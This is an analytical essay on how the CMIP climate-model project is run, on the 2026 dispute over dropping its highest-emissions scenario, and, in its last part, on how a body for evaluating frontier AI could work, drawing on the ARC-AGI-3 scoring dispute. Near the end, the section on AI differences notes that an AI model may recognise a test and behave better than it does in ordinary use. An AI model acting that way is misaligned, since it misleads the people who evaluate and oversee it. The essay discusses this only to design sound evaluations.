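The weight of one-fifth is invented for this example, and researchers disagree about how to set real weights. The method in *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* keeps all the models and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence on sensitivity. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) reviews several alternatives. One weights models by how closely they reproduce the past climate. Another also reduces the weight of models that closely resemble each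 other, since two near-copies would otherwise count twice. If the two 3.0-degree models in the example shared most of their code, a researcher might halve the weight of each, and the last average would rise from 3.1 to 3.2.

### Whether CMIP should have excluded them

CMIP did not exclude the hot models. A simulation with implausible warming can enter the archive as long as its files meet the technical requirements. The panels left the IPCC and individual users to decide which results to trust.

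Some scientists thought that even Hausfather's group had gone too far. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues replied in *Nature* with *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Deep South Challenge argues that hot models are valuable for "what if" questions. For example, the designers of a flood barrier may want to know what would happen if sensitivity were very high, even if they consider that unlikely.

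The geographer Mike Hulme objected to the other option, organising results by the amount of warming. The *Nature* comment had claimed that the world largely looks the same at 2 degrees however it gets there. Hulme replied in *Climate alone won't define future worlds* that economics, politics and technology could produce radically different worlds at the same temperature. His point matters much more for a study of hunger or migration than for a study of rainfall.

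CMIP itself has good reasons to stay out of the argument. Many panel members work for modelling centres, so they would have had to rule on their own employer's model or on a rival's. The IPCC's "likely" range would also have been a poor basis for excluding models, because the IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two-thirds, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true sensitivity lies outside the range.

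Exclusion could also have damaged the science. If a centre knew its model would be rejected for a sensitivity above 4 degrees, it would have a strong reason to adjust uncertain cloud settings until the sensitivity fell. The models would then agree more closely, but their agreement would be weaker evidence because the centres had tuned their models to produce it.

The case against CMIP's restraint is that many users do not know which models are hot or lack the expertise to correct for them. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, a presentation for the climate-impacts project ISIMIP, warned that impacts appear earlier and grow larger in simulations based on CMIP6 than in those based on CMIP5. Two of the five climate models ISIMIP had used were among the more sensitive. Climate Foresight describes a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species in a world that warmed by about 5 degrees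 by 2100 and 18 degrees by 2300. Climate Foresight calls such an extinction extremely unlikely.

BloombergQuint reports a concern, raised in a *Nature* comment, that promoting better practice was no one's job. CMIP was well placed to do it, because its core experiments are designed partly to measure sensitivity. The Panel was right not to exclude models, but it could have published each model's sensitivity next to the IPCC's range, with a short warning about simple averages. That would have taken little work, and nobody would have had to declare a model unfit. Equal weighting has not disappeared, since *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* still argued against it in August 2026.

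CMIP has since begun to give users more help. By March 2025 it had set up a working group on model selection with ISIMIP and other projects that reuse its data. A separate task team, shared with another WCRP activity, is looking for better ways to document the limits of model output for particular uses, to reduce misuse.

### What the Rapid Evaluation Framework computes

The Rapid Evaluation Framework now gives users much of the information they lacked in CMIP6. Centres have long evaluated their own models, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that the centres use different methods, scatter the results across many papers and often publish too late for the assessments. Respondents to CMIP's 2022 survey asked for open benchmarking as part of data publication. CMIP launched a version of the framework with CMIP6 data in October 2025 and one ready for CMIP7 in March 2026.

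When a centre publishes new output through ESGF, the framework checks the files, identifies and runs the tests the new data make possible, and posts the results on a public dashboard. Each test, or "diagnostic", compares part of a model's climate with observations or with other models, using one or more statistics. One common statistic is bias, the average difference from the observations. Errors can cancel out in the bias. If a model is 2 degrees too warm over half the world and 2 degrees too cold over the other half, its bias is zero, but its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference) is 2 degrees.

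The first version was designed around five or six diagnostics in each of five areas, including the atmosphere, the oceans and the impacts of climate change. It uses only monthly averages, so it cannot measure how well a model simulates a storm or a short heatwave.

One diagnostic calculates how much Arctic sea ice a model loses in September for each degree of global warming. Few CMIP models simulate both a plausible loss of ice and a plausible rise in temperature. A model that warms too much could lose about the right amount of ice for the wrong reason, and this diagnostic would reveal that. The framework also calculates each model's climate sensitivity, although this cannot be compared with a direct measurement.

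The task team that built the framework consulted widely on what to include. A survey in September 2024 drew 53 responses, and the team added two cloud diagnostics after a meeting with specialists in satellite observations. It later dropped three of the selected diagnostics because none of the framework's existing software packages could calculate them. If two packages calculated the same thing differently, the team chose the one that needed the least computing and the fewest variables. This rule avoided long arguments, but it may not always select the best method.

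### Why it does not rank models

CMIP warns users not to read the results as identifying "good" or "bad" models, mainly because a model can simulate rainfall well and ocean temperatures badly. The best choice therefore depends on what the user is studying. Even a single diagnostic can hide differences in performance. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, the Australian model ACCESS-ESM1-5 gets the global timing of seasonal plant growth about right but makes the seasonal swing too weak. In the tropics, it produces too much growth and the timing is worse.

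Small differences between models may also mean nothing, because most of the diagnostics do not yet allow for uncertainty in the observations and do not account for chance variation between runs of the same model. The CMIP Panel's minimum for drawing conclusions about CMIP7 as a whole is results from at least three centres and three models, and the dashboard will carry a warning until both numbers exceed 20.

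Still, the framework converts some of its statistics into scores between 0 and 1, which anyone can use to rank models. Hoffman and colleagues think that centres would gain little by tuning their models to the tests, because there are many tests and the observational datasets do not fully agree. This is convincing for the full set, but a centre could tune its model to a few prominent diagnostics. It can run the framework privately as often as it likes before publishing. CMIP has good reason to allow this, since a private run can also reveal faulty data before anyone else downloads them.

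### Why it is getting its own panel

CMIP's task teams are temporary, but someone has to choose tests and update the observations for as long as the framework is in use. In March 2025 CMIP suggested to the JSC that a permanent group under ESMO could take over the team's work. *Rapid Evaluation Framework development timeline* (2025) gives ESMO responsibility for development after the CMIP7 launch, and WCRP scheduled the handover for 2026. The new panel was still being formed in August. ESMO is a sensible choice because projects outside CMIP, such as those on regional climate and ice sheets, are also likely to use the framework.

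Hoffman and colleagues expect the panel to bring together software developers, modellers, providers of observations and other Earth system scientists. It will decide which diagnostics and datasets have priority, work with ESGF and propose a long-term governance structure to WCRP. The framework's maintainers will probably have to find their own funding, so a diagnostic the panel considers urgent could wait years if nobody pays for the programming.

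The panel's choices will matter to the centres, which are likely to work hardest on the faults the dashboard shows. Panel members will have their own interests, since a developer may favour tests from a particular package and a modeller may favour tests that suit a particular model. The panel's planned duties do not include hearing complaints from a centre that considers a test unfair.

A centre has some protection because the code is open and the dashboard shows which datasets went into each result. The centre can repeat a calculation, publish any fault it finds and propose a better diagnostic on a public discussion board. That should be enough to resolve a mistake in the code. If a centre accepts the calculation but thinks the test measures the wrong thing, the panel will have to decide, and it should publish its procedure before users rely on the CMIP7 results.

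## The 2026 dispute over dropping the highest-emissions scenario

In April 2026 ScenarioMIP, the satellite project that designs CMIP's future emissions scenarios, published a new set without the very high emissions of RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. Climate modellers regarded this as a routine update. President Trump presented it as a confession and attributed it to the wrong organisation. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who had criticised RCP8.5 for years, argued that the people behind the scenarios are accountable to almost nobody. CMIP's documents contradict several of Pielke's claims, but he seems to be right on one important point, because ScenarioMIP's steering committee appears to have no public rules on its members' interests.

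### What the old scenario assumed

RCP8.5 was one of four scenarios that scientists developed in the early 2010s to give climate modellers a common range of futures. The 8.5 is the extra heating that human emissions cause by 2100, in watts per square metre. As McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather explain in *Factcheck* (2026), RCP8.5 was meant to sit at roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios that assumed no climate policy. It combined high population growth with a dramatic expansion of coal. The coal expansion looked less strange then than it does now, because global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the previous decade.

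SSP5-8.5 replaced RCP8.5 in CMIP6, with similar emissions and a fuller account of the economy behind them. Actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but their growth then slowed, and over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario. In 2017 two scientists called the five-fold increase in coal use that RCP8.5 required "exceptionally unlikely". Some research papers nonetheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which Detlef van Vuuren, one of ScenarioMIP's three co-chairs, says it never was.

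### How ScenarioMIP chose a lower ceiling

The replacement took almost three years. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, where researchers from several fields outlined it. ScenarioMIP then enlarged its steering committee, recruited an advisory group of about 80 people and presented its first ideas in two webinars. The advisers reviewed a draft in late 2023, and anyone could comment on the next one in May 2024. The committee submitted its paper to *Geoscientific Model Development* that December. The journal opened the preprint for public discussion on 30 January 2025, accepted the revised paper a year later and published it on 7 April 2026.

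The journal review came late, much as it had for the endorsed projects in CMIP6. Teams started turning the design into emissions figures in September 2024, before the committee had submitted the paper. A referee could still improve the text, but changing the top scenario would have meant repeating months of work.

The committee wanted a High scenario "as high as plausible", meaning that its emissions had a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. It judged that SSP5-8.5 no longer met this standard because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment and decline to give the scenarios probabilities, since the available methods depend on choices that many researchers do not share.

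The outcome was not decided in advance. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), Van Vuuren says that the committee had asked the emissions modellers to explore different options, and that some participants had expected a slightly more extreme scenario. Harvey also reports that the committee dropped the scenario partly because it considered emissions that high no longer useful to policymakers. This reason is separate from likelihood, because an unlikely scenario can still be useful for testing a sea wall. A committee that cares about usefulness therefore has to decide which users to consider.

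In the new High scenario, governments abandon climate policy, countries turn inward and renewables stop getting cheaper. The world burns considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves contain, though less than the total that geologists think may exist. The scenario also deliberately assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy, because researchers who study the damage will add it later and would otherwise count it twice. But this assumption makes the scenario less realistic at the levels of warming where the damage would be greatest.

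ScenarioMIP used integrated assessment models to produce the figures. These models link the economy, energy and land use and calculate the resulting emissions. Seven modelling teams took part (ScenarioMIP, 2026), and several models produced a version of each scenario. A working group of the modellers' own association, the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), organised the selection of one version of each, called the marker, for the climate models to use. ScenarioMIP discussed the choices with representatives of the CMIP Panel and potential users.

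The table compares the old and new top scenarios, using the figures in McSweeney and colleagues.

| Scenario | Central estimate of warming | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.3°C | 3.2–5.4°C | 2081–2100 |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C | 2081–2100 |
| New High | 3.3°C | 2.5–4.4°C | 2100 |

The central estimate has fallen by 1.1 degrees, and the fall would be somewhat larger if all three figures were for 2100, when temperatures in the old scenarios were still rising. But the ranges overlap a great deal. If the climate is more sensitive than expected, warming in the new High scenario could still reach 4.4 degrees, the central estimate for SSP5-8.5. Warming in the High scenario also continues after 2100, and Harvey reports that by 2150 it reaches about the level that RCP8.5 would have reached by the end of this century.

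ScenarioMIP dropped the lowest pathways as well, because emissions in the 2020s have not fallen as those pathways assumed. The lowest new scenario peaks at about 1.7 degrees of warming before returning to 1.5 by 2100. Van Vuuren regards the update as bad news overall. The worst outcome has become less likely, but it is too late to meet the Paris Agreement's most ambitious target without overshooting it first.

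### The president's post and the IPCC's answer

On 16 May Trump wrote on his social media platform that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections were wrong. He presumably meant the IPCC. His administration had already objected to federal agencies' use of the RCP8.5 scenario in an executive order of May 2025. That objection had some merit, since scientists had themselves warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. The post was mistaken, because the IPCC had made no such admission and scenarios are used to explore what would follow from certain emissions, not to predict those emissions.

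Several news outlets repeated the error, and it was not confined to Trump's supporters. A science magazine ran the headline *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. On 20 May the IPCC replied that the paper came from the research community, under WCRP's coordination. It added that it does not own the new scenarios or any of those in its last assessment, and will assess the paper along with the rest of the literature.

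This is correct, but the confusion is understandable because the two organisations are closely linked. WMO, one of WCRP's sponsors, also co-founded the IPCC. ScenarioMIP timed its scenarios for the next IPCC reports and consulted the IPCC's leaders, although van Vuuren says their comments counted no more than any other reviewer's. SSP5-8.5 was one of five illustrative scenarios in the IPCC's last assessment, so most readers had encountered it there.

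The separation also means that the IPCC's 195 member governments, which agree on the outlines of its reports, have no vote on the scenarios through the IPCC. This protects the scenarios from a government that wants the high or low end removed. But a government that considers the scenarios badly chosen can do little except send in comments like everyone else.

### Pielke's case against the scenario makers

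In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke argues that scientists whose work affects trillions of dollars should meet the standards of an official advisory body, though he alleges no wrongdoing. He notes that governments use the scenarios to plan coastal defences and estimate the cost of carbon emissions, and that central banks use related scenarios to test whether commercial banks could survive climate shocks.

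Pielke estimates that about 200 people at some 15 institutions build the scenarios, and that two institutions dominate: IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Of the 29 people credited with the scenario dataset, 16 have a post at one or the other. The concentration is much weaker among the people who designed the scenarios, as only 11 of the design paper's 44 authors list either institute as an affiliation. On a membership list that CMIP published in 2024, three of the steering committee's 21 members came from the two institutes, and none of the co-chairs did. Pielke's figure for the dataset matters most for the choice of markers, because the modellers' own association organised that choice and IIASA has been the association's secretariat since 2024.

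Pielke also found that 21 of the 64 people who worked on the new paper or dataset had co-written at least one of the papers behind the earlier scenario sets. This is less damning than he suggests, since two-thirds had not, and a small speciality will always have some veterans. The way the committee renews its membership is a better target for criticism. All 14 members whom ScenarioMIP (2023) listed in July 2023 were still there after the committee was enlarged. Anyone could apply for the new places, but CMIP's *ScenarioMIP call for members of Scientific Steering Committee and Advisory Group* left the decision to the existing committee. A candidate for the CMIP Panel, by contrast, needed the approval of its parent body.

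The evidence on funders is weaker. ClimateWorks and Bloomberg Philanthropies, two philanthropic funders that campaign for faster emission cuts, have paid for work by IIASA, PIK and a US team. But the money Pielke documents was for the central banks' scenarios, and he shows no payment from either funder for the CMIP7 set. The University of Reading hosted the 2023 meeting, and the CMIP project office helped to pay for it. The outcome also doesn't fit the suspicion very well, because Pielke accuses these funders of promoting extreme scenarios and the committee removed the most extreme one. Still, a scientist can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, and readers should be able to find out who else pays the scenario designers without relying on a newsletter.

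His point about poorer countries is partly out of date. Before the enlargement, every member of the committee worked in Europe, the United States or Japan. The seven who joined work in Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Pakistan and South Africa. They brought the share from outside the high-income countries to exactly a third. That is the minimum WCRP (2022) expects of its top committees, and more than the CMIP Panel's core group has reached. However, the seven joined only after the Reading meeting had produced its outlines. The imbalance is also larger among the authors. Pielke counted 36 institutions, of which one was Chinese and two were African.

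The imbalance could affect the content of the scenarios. Pielke cites Indian researchers who examined 556 scenarios from the last IPCC assessment and found that in all of them, regions with 60% of the world's population still had below-average income per person in 2050. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that fairness between countries is important but leave it to later research. They argue that a climate model responds to total CO2 emissions in the same way wherever the emissions come from. This is a good answer for the physics, but it is less convincing for people who will use the accompanying figures on income and land use, because many of them will treat the published version as the standard one.

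### Which rules exist and which do not

Pielke's most serious charge is that he could find no public CMIP documents setting out the basic rules of an advisory body, such as terms of reference, a selection procedure, public comment and disclosure of interests.

This is wrong about the CMIP Panel. CMIP published the Panel's terms of reference on 13 September 2024, and the Panel's web page links to them and to the log of its decisions. In March 2025 CMIP also described its four-step process for selecting new Panel members, which includes checking the selectors for conflicts of interest. Pielke concedes in a footnote that the infrastructure panel has public terms, which does not fit the sweeping claim in his main text. He is also wrong that the public had no chance to comment on the scenarios, because it could comment in 2024 and again in 2025.

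Pielke supports the charge with what looks like an admission by CMIP, but his quotation joins two separate passages from CMIP's March 2025 report to the JSC. The first is the request for clearer guidance for groups below the top committees. The second, after an ellipsis, is about the "informal consortium producing these datasets". In the report, "these datasets" are the forcing datasets, but a reader of Pielke's version would take them to be the scenarios. Another passage in the report would have supported him better, and he could have quoted it intact. In it, CMIP's leaders suggest closer ties with the scenario modellers to ensure "adequate structural support".

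The 2023 call for members of ScenarioMIP's steering committee described their duties, which include deciding parts of the experimental design, and listed expertise and diversity as considerations in choosing them. Neither the call nor the committee's web page had terms of reference, limits on service or rules on conflicts of interest. WCRP's membership guidelines probably do not apply to the committee, because they bind only top steering committees. WCRP says its 2025 guidelines on terms of reference also cover any other body that the JSC convenes, but ScenarioMIP's committee does not appear to be one.

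The CMIP Panel has written rules, but the committee that decided how high future emissions could plausibly go apparently has no publicly available ones. Pielke was therefore wrong about CMIP as a whole, though he was probably right about this committee, which mattered most in the dispute.

He compares it with the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts declare their jobs, investments and research funding for the previous five years, and which excludes anyone with active commercial ties to the industry concerned. Those rules would need some changes for ScenarioMIP, which does not license products and where a ban on outside funding could exclude most of the people who know how to build a scenario. But the 21 members could each publish a page on their employers, funders and advisory posts without much trouble. CMIP's infrastructure panel already requires its members to disclose conflicts,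 although not in public.

### What the scientists answered

In the best-known reply, *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, Gavin Schmidt (2026), director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, calls the uproar bad faith. He argues that each phase of CMIP has had new scenarios because the old ones start from years that have since passed. He says the change was planned for years and denies that it is an admission about the earlier scenarios. Hausfather, Peters and Forster use a stronger term in *On the death of RCP8.5*, calling the change a "formal retirement".

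Schmidt also defends the use of very high scenarios. In one comparison of ice sheet models, none melted Greenland as fast as observed, even under RCP8.5. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated input may give a more realistic result. The IPCC's last assessment also described the world at 3 and 4 degrees of warming by averaging the models that reached those levels, and in practice enough models reached them only under SSP5-8.5. Pielke replied under the article that he has always accepted such exploratory uses, so the two men disagree less on this point than their tone suggests.

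Researchers still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, a co-author of the new paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and became implausible because the world slowed the growth of emissions. Pielke thinks the coal assumption was wrong from the start. If Smith is right, the update is partly a success for climate policy, whereas on Pielke's view scientists took far too long to correct a mistake. The growth in coal use before 2011 supports Smith, though ten years of growth is weak evidence for a trend lasting the rest of the century. Either way, the correction was slow. Critics had explained the problem with the coal assumption by 2017, and the replacement appeared nine years later.

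Schmidt accepts the complaint about slowness. He thinks scenarios should be updated far more often than about once a decade, and that yearly updates would be possible if funders made them a priority. He also criticises banks and consultants for treating projections as predictions. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, told Harvey that the scientists share the blame for such mistakes because they have been reluctant to tell users how likely each scenario is. None of these replies addresses how ScenarioMIP chooses its committee or handles its members' interests.

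### The proposed agreement with the scenario modellers

WCRP had taken up part of the problem before Trump's post. In April 2026, the JSC proposed two memoranda of understanding. One would be with the IAMC because, WCRP reports, CMIP wanted "a more structured relationship" with the association. That memorandum and the proposed agreement with ESGF still seemed to be pending in early December.

CMIP depends on the IAMC for every emissions figure in its scenarios, yet it has no authority over the association or its members. The IAMC has an elected steering committee that decides by consensus, as IAMC's *Scientific Steering Committee* sets out, so CMIP would at least have a recognised body to negotiate with. In its 2025 report, CMIP said it wanted closer ties for timely delivery, support and visibility. To answer Pielke's valid criticism, an agreement would also need to state who selects the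 markers and by what criteria, and require the people involved to publish their interests. ScenarioMIP could adopt such rules for its own committee without waiting for WCRP or the IAMC.

### Since the embargo ended

During the dispute in May, outsiders could read the design paper, but an embargo barred them from publishing analyses of the emissions data until 1 September. The embargo covered both academic papers and social media posts. It may have protected the teams that produced the data, but it also kept critics from publicly testing the new High scenario when interest was greatest.

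The arguments resumed as soon as it lifted. That day, Hausfather (2026) published *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, a long guide to the new set. On 7 September, in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, Pielke (2026) compared the replacement with the long decline in carbon released per unit of energy. A week later, in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, he put the median warming by 2100 at 2.1 degrees in the scenarios he considers plausible. Van Vuuren estimates that the world is heading for 2.5 to 3 degrees.

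The next dispute was over the word "forecasts", which Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used for the new projections in a *New York Times* article of 22 September. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, correctly objected that the projections are not forecasts. He also accused the pair of bringing RCP8.5 back under another name. Hausfather had co-written the fact-check that corrected Trump for the same confusion, and he also sat on ScenarioMIP's advisory group. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler took the opposite side to Pielke that month in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*.

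By mid-November, modelling centres had begun to submit CMIP7 data, and EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) announced a session on the first results. As more centres run the High scenario, researchers will be able to replace the provisional 3.3 degrees, which comes from a much simpler climate model. ScenarioMIP's committee will still have to judge whether emissions that high are plausible, because the simulations take emissions as an input and cannot test them.

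## What a comparable body for frontier AI evaluation would have to do

A body that did for frontier AI what CMIP does for climate models would have to choose a small core of tests for every frontier model, admit specialist tests alongside it, set testing conditions, publish the results and settle challenges. CMIP's practice offers a starting point for the first four jobs but very little guidance on settling challenges. Even its useful rules would need changing, because AI developers are commercial rivals, many tests have to stay secret and a result can affect whether a company releases a product.

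### CMIP's functions as AI tasks

CMIP's core set of experiments is small and close to the modelling centres' normal work. A core set of AI evaluations could likewise start from tests that developers already run before a release, such as long programming tasks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

Cost is a good reason to keep the core small. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups. The twelve costs listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* add up to about $360,000. That is several times what WCRP allocated to all of ESMO's groups, though climate centres pay for their own simulations.

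An AI core would be much harder to keep stable than a climate one, because AI tests quickly stop being useful. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer show which is better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By November it was 100%.

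A panel would therefore have to keep the method constant and replace the tasks. It could run the old and new tasks on the same models for one round so that researchers can link the two sets of scores. If three models score 90, 80 and 70% on the old tasks and 60, 50 and 40% on the new ones, the new tasks are about 30 points harder for models of that ability, and the lower scores do not mean that the models have become less capable.

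CMIP6 required more than one group to try an experiment before it was endorsed, and the same rule would work well for specialist AI tests. If two evaluators get very different results from the same test, the test is probably flawed. CMIP6 also required about eight modelling centres to be willing to take part. That rule would work badly for AI, because there are few frontier developers and they could keep out a test for deception by declining to take it. An AI panel should instead ask whether independent evaluators can run the test and whether anyone needs the results. It would also have to reject some proposals, which the CMIP Panel rarely did.

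CMIP's forcing datasets give every climate model the same inputs. The equivalent for AI would be to give every model the same instructions, tools, memory, number of attempts and spending limit. But identical conditions can favour one model over another if developers trained the models to work in different ways, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows.

CMIP's archive lets any researcher download climate model output and repeat an analysis. An AI body could publish its settings, its costs and much of what the tested model did. ARC Prize, for example, posts replays of individual games. The body could not publish hidden tasks, so outsiders could not check everything, and a second trusted laboratory would have to repeat some of the tests.

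A climate centre can refuse to run an optional experiment it dislikes, but an AI developer could easily use that freedom to avoid a bad result. A wrong score could also drive away a developer's customers within days, so an AI body would need a written procedure, with deadlines, for handling objections.

### How one model got two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

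When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it required every model on the official leaderboard to use the same system prompt and no custom software. It wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of people who had built a system for the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a supporting experiment with Duke University. With hand-built software, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

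OpenAI challenged the rule in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, as its products do, the score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

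François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

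ARC Prize has since reported results from two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model selects. The provider adapter uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own model. The table's standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Its other figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and appear to be adapter scores.

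| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads in one setup and OpenAI's in the other. The three models are 31 points apart in the standard setup but less than three points apart with the adapter, so the choice of setup also determines how well the test can distinguish between them.

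### What a panel would have to rule on

A panel would first have to decide which score counts, depending on what people want to know. The standard score is better for comparing developers, provided the interface does not put any of them at a disadvantage, while the adapter score better reflects what a customer can get from the product. CMIP7 has a similar trade-off and lets centres drive the historical simulation with either CO2 concentrations or emissions.

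When testing for a dangerous ability, the panel should use the strongest setup that an ordinary user could reproduce. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 tested such an ability and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%. GPT-6.2 Astra would score below 80% in the standard setup and above it with the adapter. Users would have the adapter's features, so the lower score would be falsely reassuring.

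Chollet's distinction is a good basis for deciding who may propose another setup, but some cases are hard to classify. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They ran the games with Claude Opus 4.8, reran the lower-scoring ones with Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They reported about 99% on the public tasks, which ARC Prize has not verified. They present the method as a general way of reasoning, but they introduced it on this benchmark.

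Under ARC Prize's testing policy, outside teams normally submit to a separate community leaderboard, and the foundation's board decides which claims to verify. But the official tests allow a developer's own memory features. A fairer rule would let anyone propose a setup, on the same conditions, before the hidden tests begin. The panel could then try it on unfamiliar games to see whether it works beyond the ones its builders had studied.

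Both scores should be public, and ARC Prize's policy is to report them separately with clear labels. But its summary table has only one ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model, which for GPT-6.2 is 100%. Developers also have a reason to quote the higher number. The opening of OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% without mentioning the setup, although the same model had scored 62.7% in the standard setup. ARC Prize already controls where developers may display its "verified" badge, so it could require anyone using the badge to print both scores together.

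Even those two September figures are not quite comparable, because each is the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort. The 62.7% in the standard setup came from the maximum level, while the 99.9% with the adapter came from a lower one. The adapter score at the maximum level was 98.6%. Across effort levels, scores varied by 45 points in the standard setup and by about three with the adapter. ARC Prize also uses a single run, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. A panel should name the main effort level in advance and repeat at least some runs.

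ARC Prize's policy has no appeal procedure for a developer that thinks a setup is unfair. The board investigates suspected cheating, with advice from an academic panel, but OpenAI had to make its case in a blog post and in private discussions. That worked, and the new adapter results appeared about five weeks after the post, but a developer with a smaller audience might have waited much longer.

An appeal should go to people who did not design the test and do not work for any developer whose model takes it. They could have 30 days to decide, and the disputed score would stay public during that time with a note beside it. They would also need power over exceptions to the rules. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the hidden tasks to $10,000, but every reported cost for GPT-6 Astra was above $17,000. There may be a good reason, but a rival developer would want to know who approved the exception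 and whether its own model could exceed the limit too.

### Differences that change the rules

Climate modelling centres compete for prestige and funding, but an AI developer can also gain or lose customers depending on how its model scores against its competitors' on the same tests. It therefore has a stronger incentive than a climate centre to influence the choice of tests, and its rivals have equally strong reason to suspect that it has done so. Developers' employees should not vote on the tests, even though modellers' votes have helped CMIP keep its requests practical.

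Keeping test questions secret creates a second governance problem, because somebody has to hold them. ARC Prize keeps a hidden set for testing commercial models and a more restricted one for its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the best scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training or that its developer has tuned it to the test. The tasks must still pass through the developers' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to retain them but acknowledges that some may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

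An AI panel would have to limit which of its own members could see the secret test tasks and record who had seen them, because a scientist who helped write a test could later join a developer and take valuable knowledge along. CMIP has little need for such precautions, since a modelling centre gains nothing by learning in advance that an experiment will quadruple CO2. ARC Prize requires its staff and board members to disclose previous or pending employment with a developer and to stay out of decisions about that developer, which is a sensible minimum.

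Some results are also dangerous to publish. If a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon, the evaluator cannot post the transcript for other researchers to check. It could still publish the overall result and show the details to a few cleared reviewers. But a developer could describe an embarrassing result as dangerous. The panel should therefore be able to remove specific passages for security reasons, but not to hide that a test took place or its general outcome. It should also publish a log of the kinds of material it removed.

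Unlike a climate model, which runs the same equations whether or not anyone is evaluating it, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A well-known common core of tests makes this more likely, because later models can learn from public descriptions of it. Evaluators could vary the tests, include some that resemble everyday work and compare the results with behaviour after release. They would have to treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because bad behaviour at least shows that the model can misbehave.

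Timing also matters much more than in CMIP. If a developer tests a model before release and finds that it is dangerous, the result could delay a product worth a great deal of money. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's public release. That works for a reasoning score but is too late for a safety warning. The rule also sets no deadline for a model that the company never releases, even if thousands of its staff use it. An AI body would need a publication deadline that runs from the end of testing, and a way to alert a government sooner in serious cases.

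### Whether an AI body could avoid verdicts

CMIP does not certify or rank models. An AI body could adopt the same policy, but other people would probably rank the models anyway. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) combines many tests into one index and places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. In the same article, Astra leads on robotics and on building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable leads on factual knowledge and the hardest physics problems. A customer who needs a model for robotics would learn little from the overall ranking, and CMIP avoids identifying "good" and "bad" climate models for essentially the same reason.

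The body could therefore publish results test by test, with a margin of error and no total score. It could also verify a measurement without approving the model. ARC Prize's badge does roughly this, confirming that a score came from the official process on hidden tasks. But many readers will take "verified" to mean more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the strength of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize had expressly declined to claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

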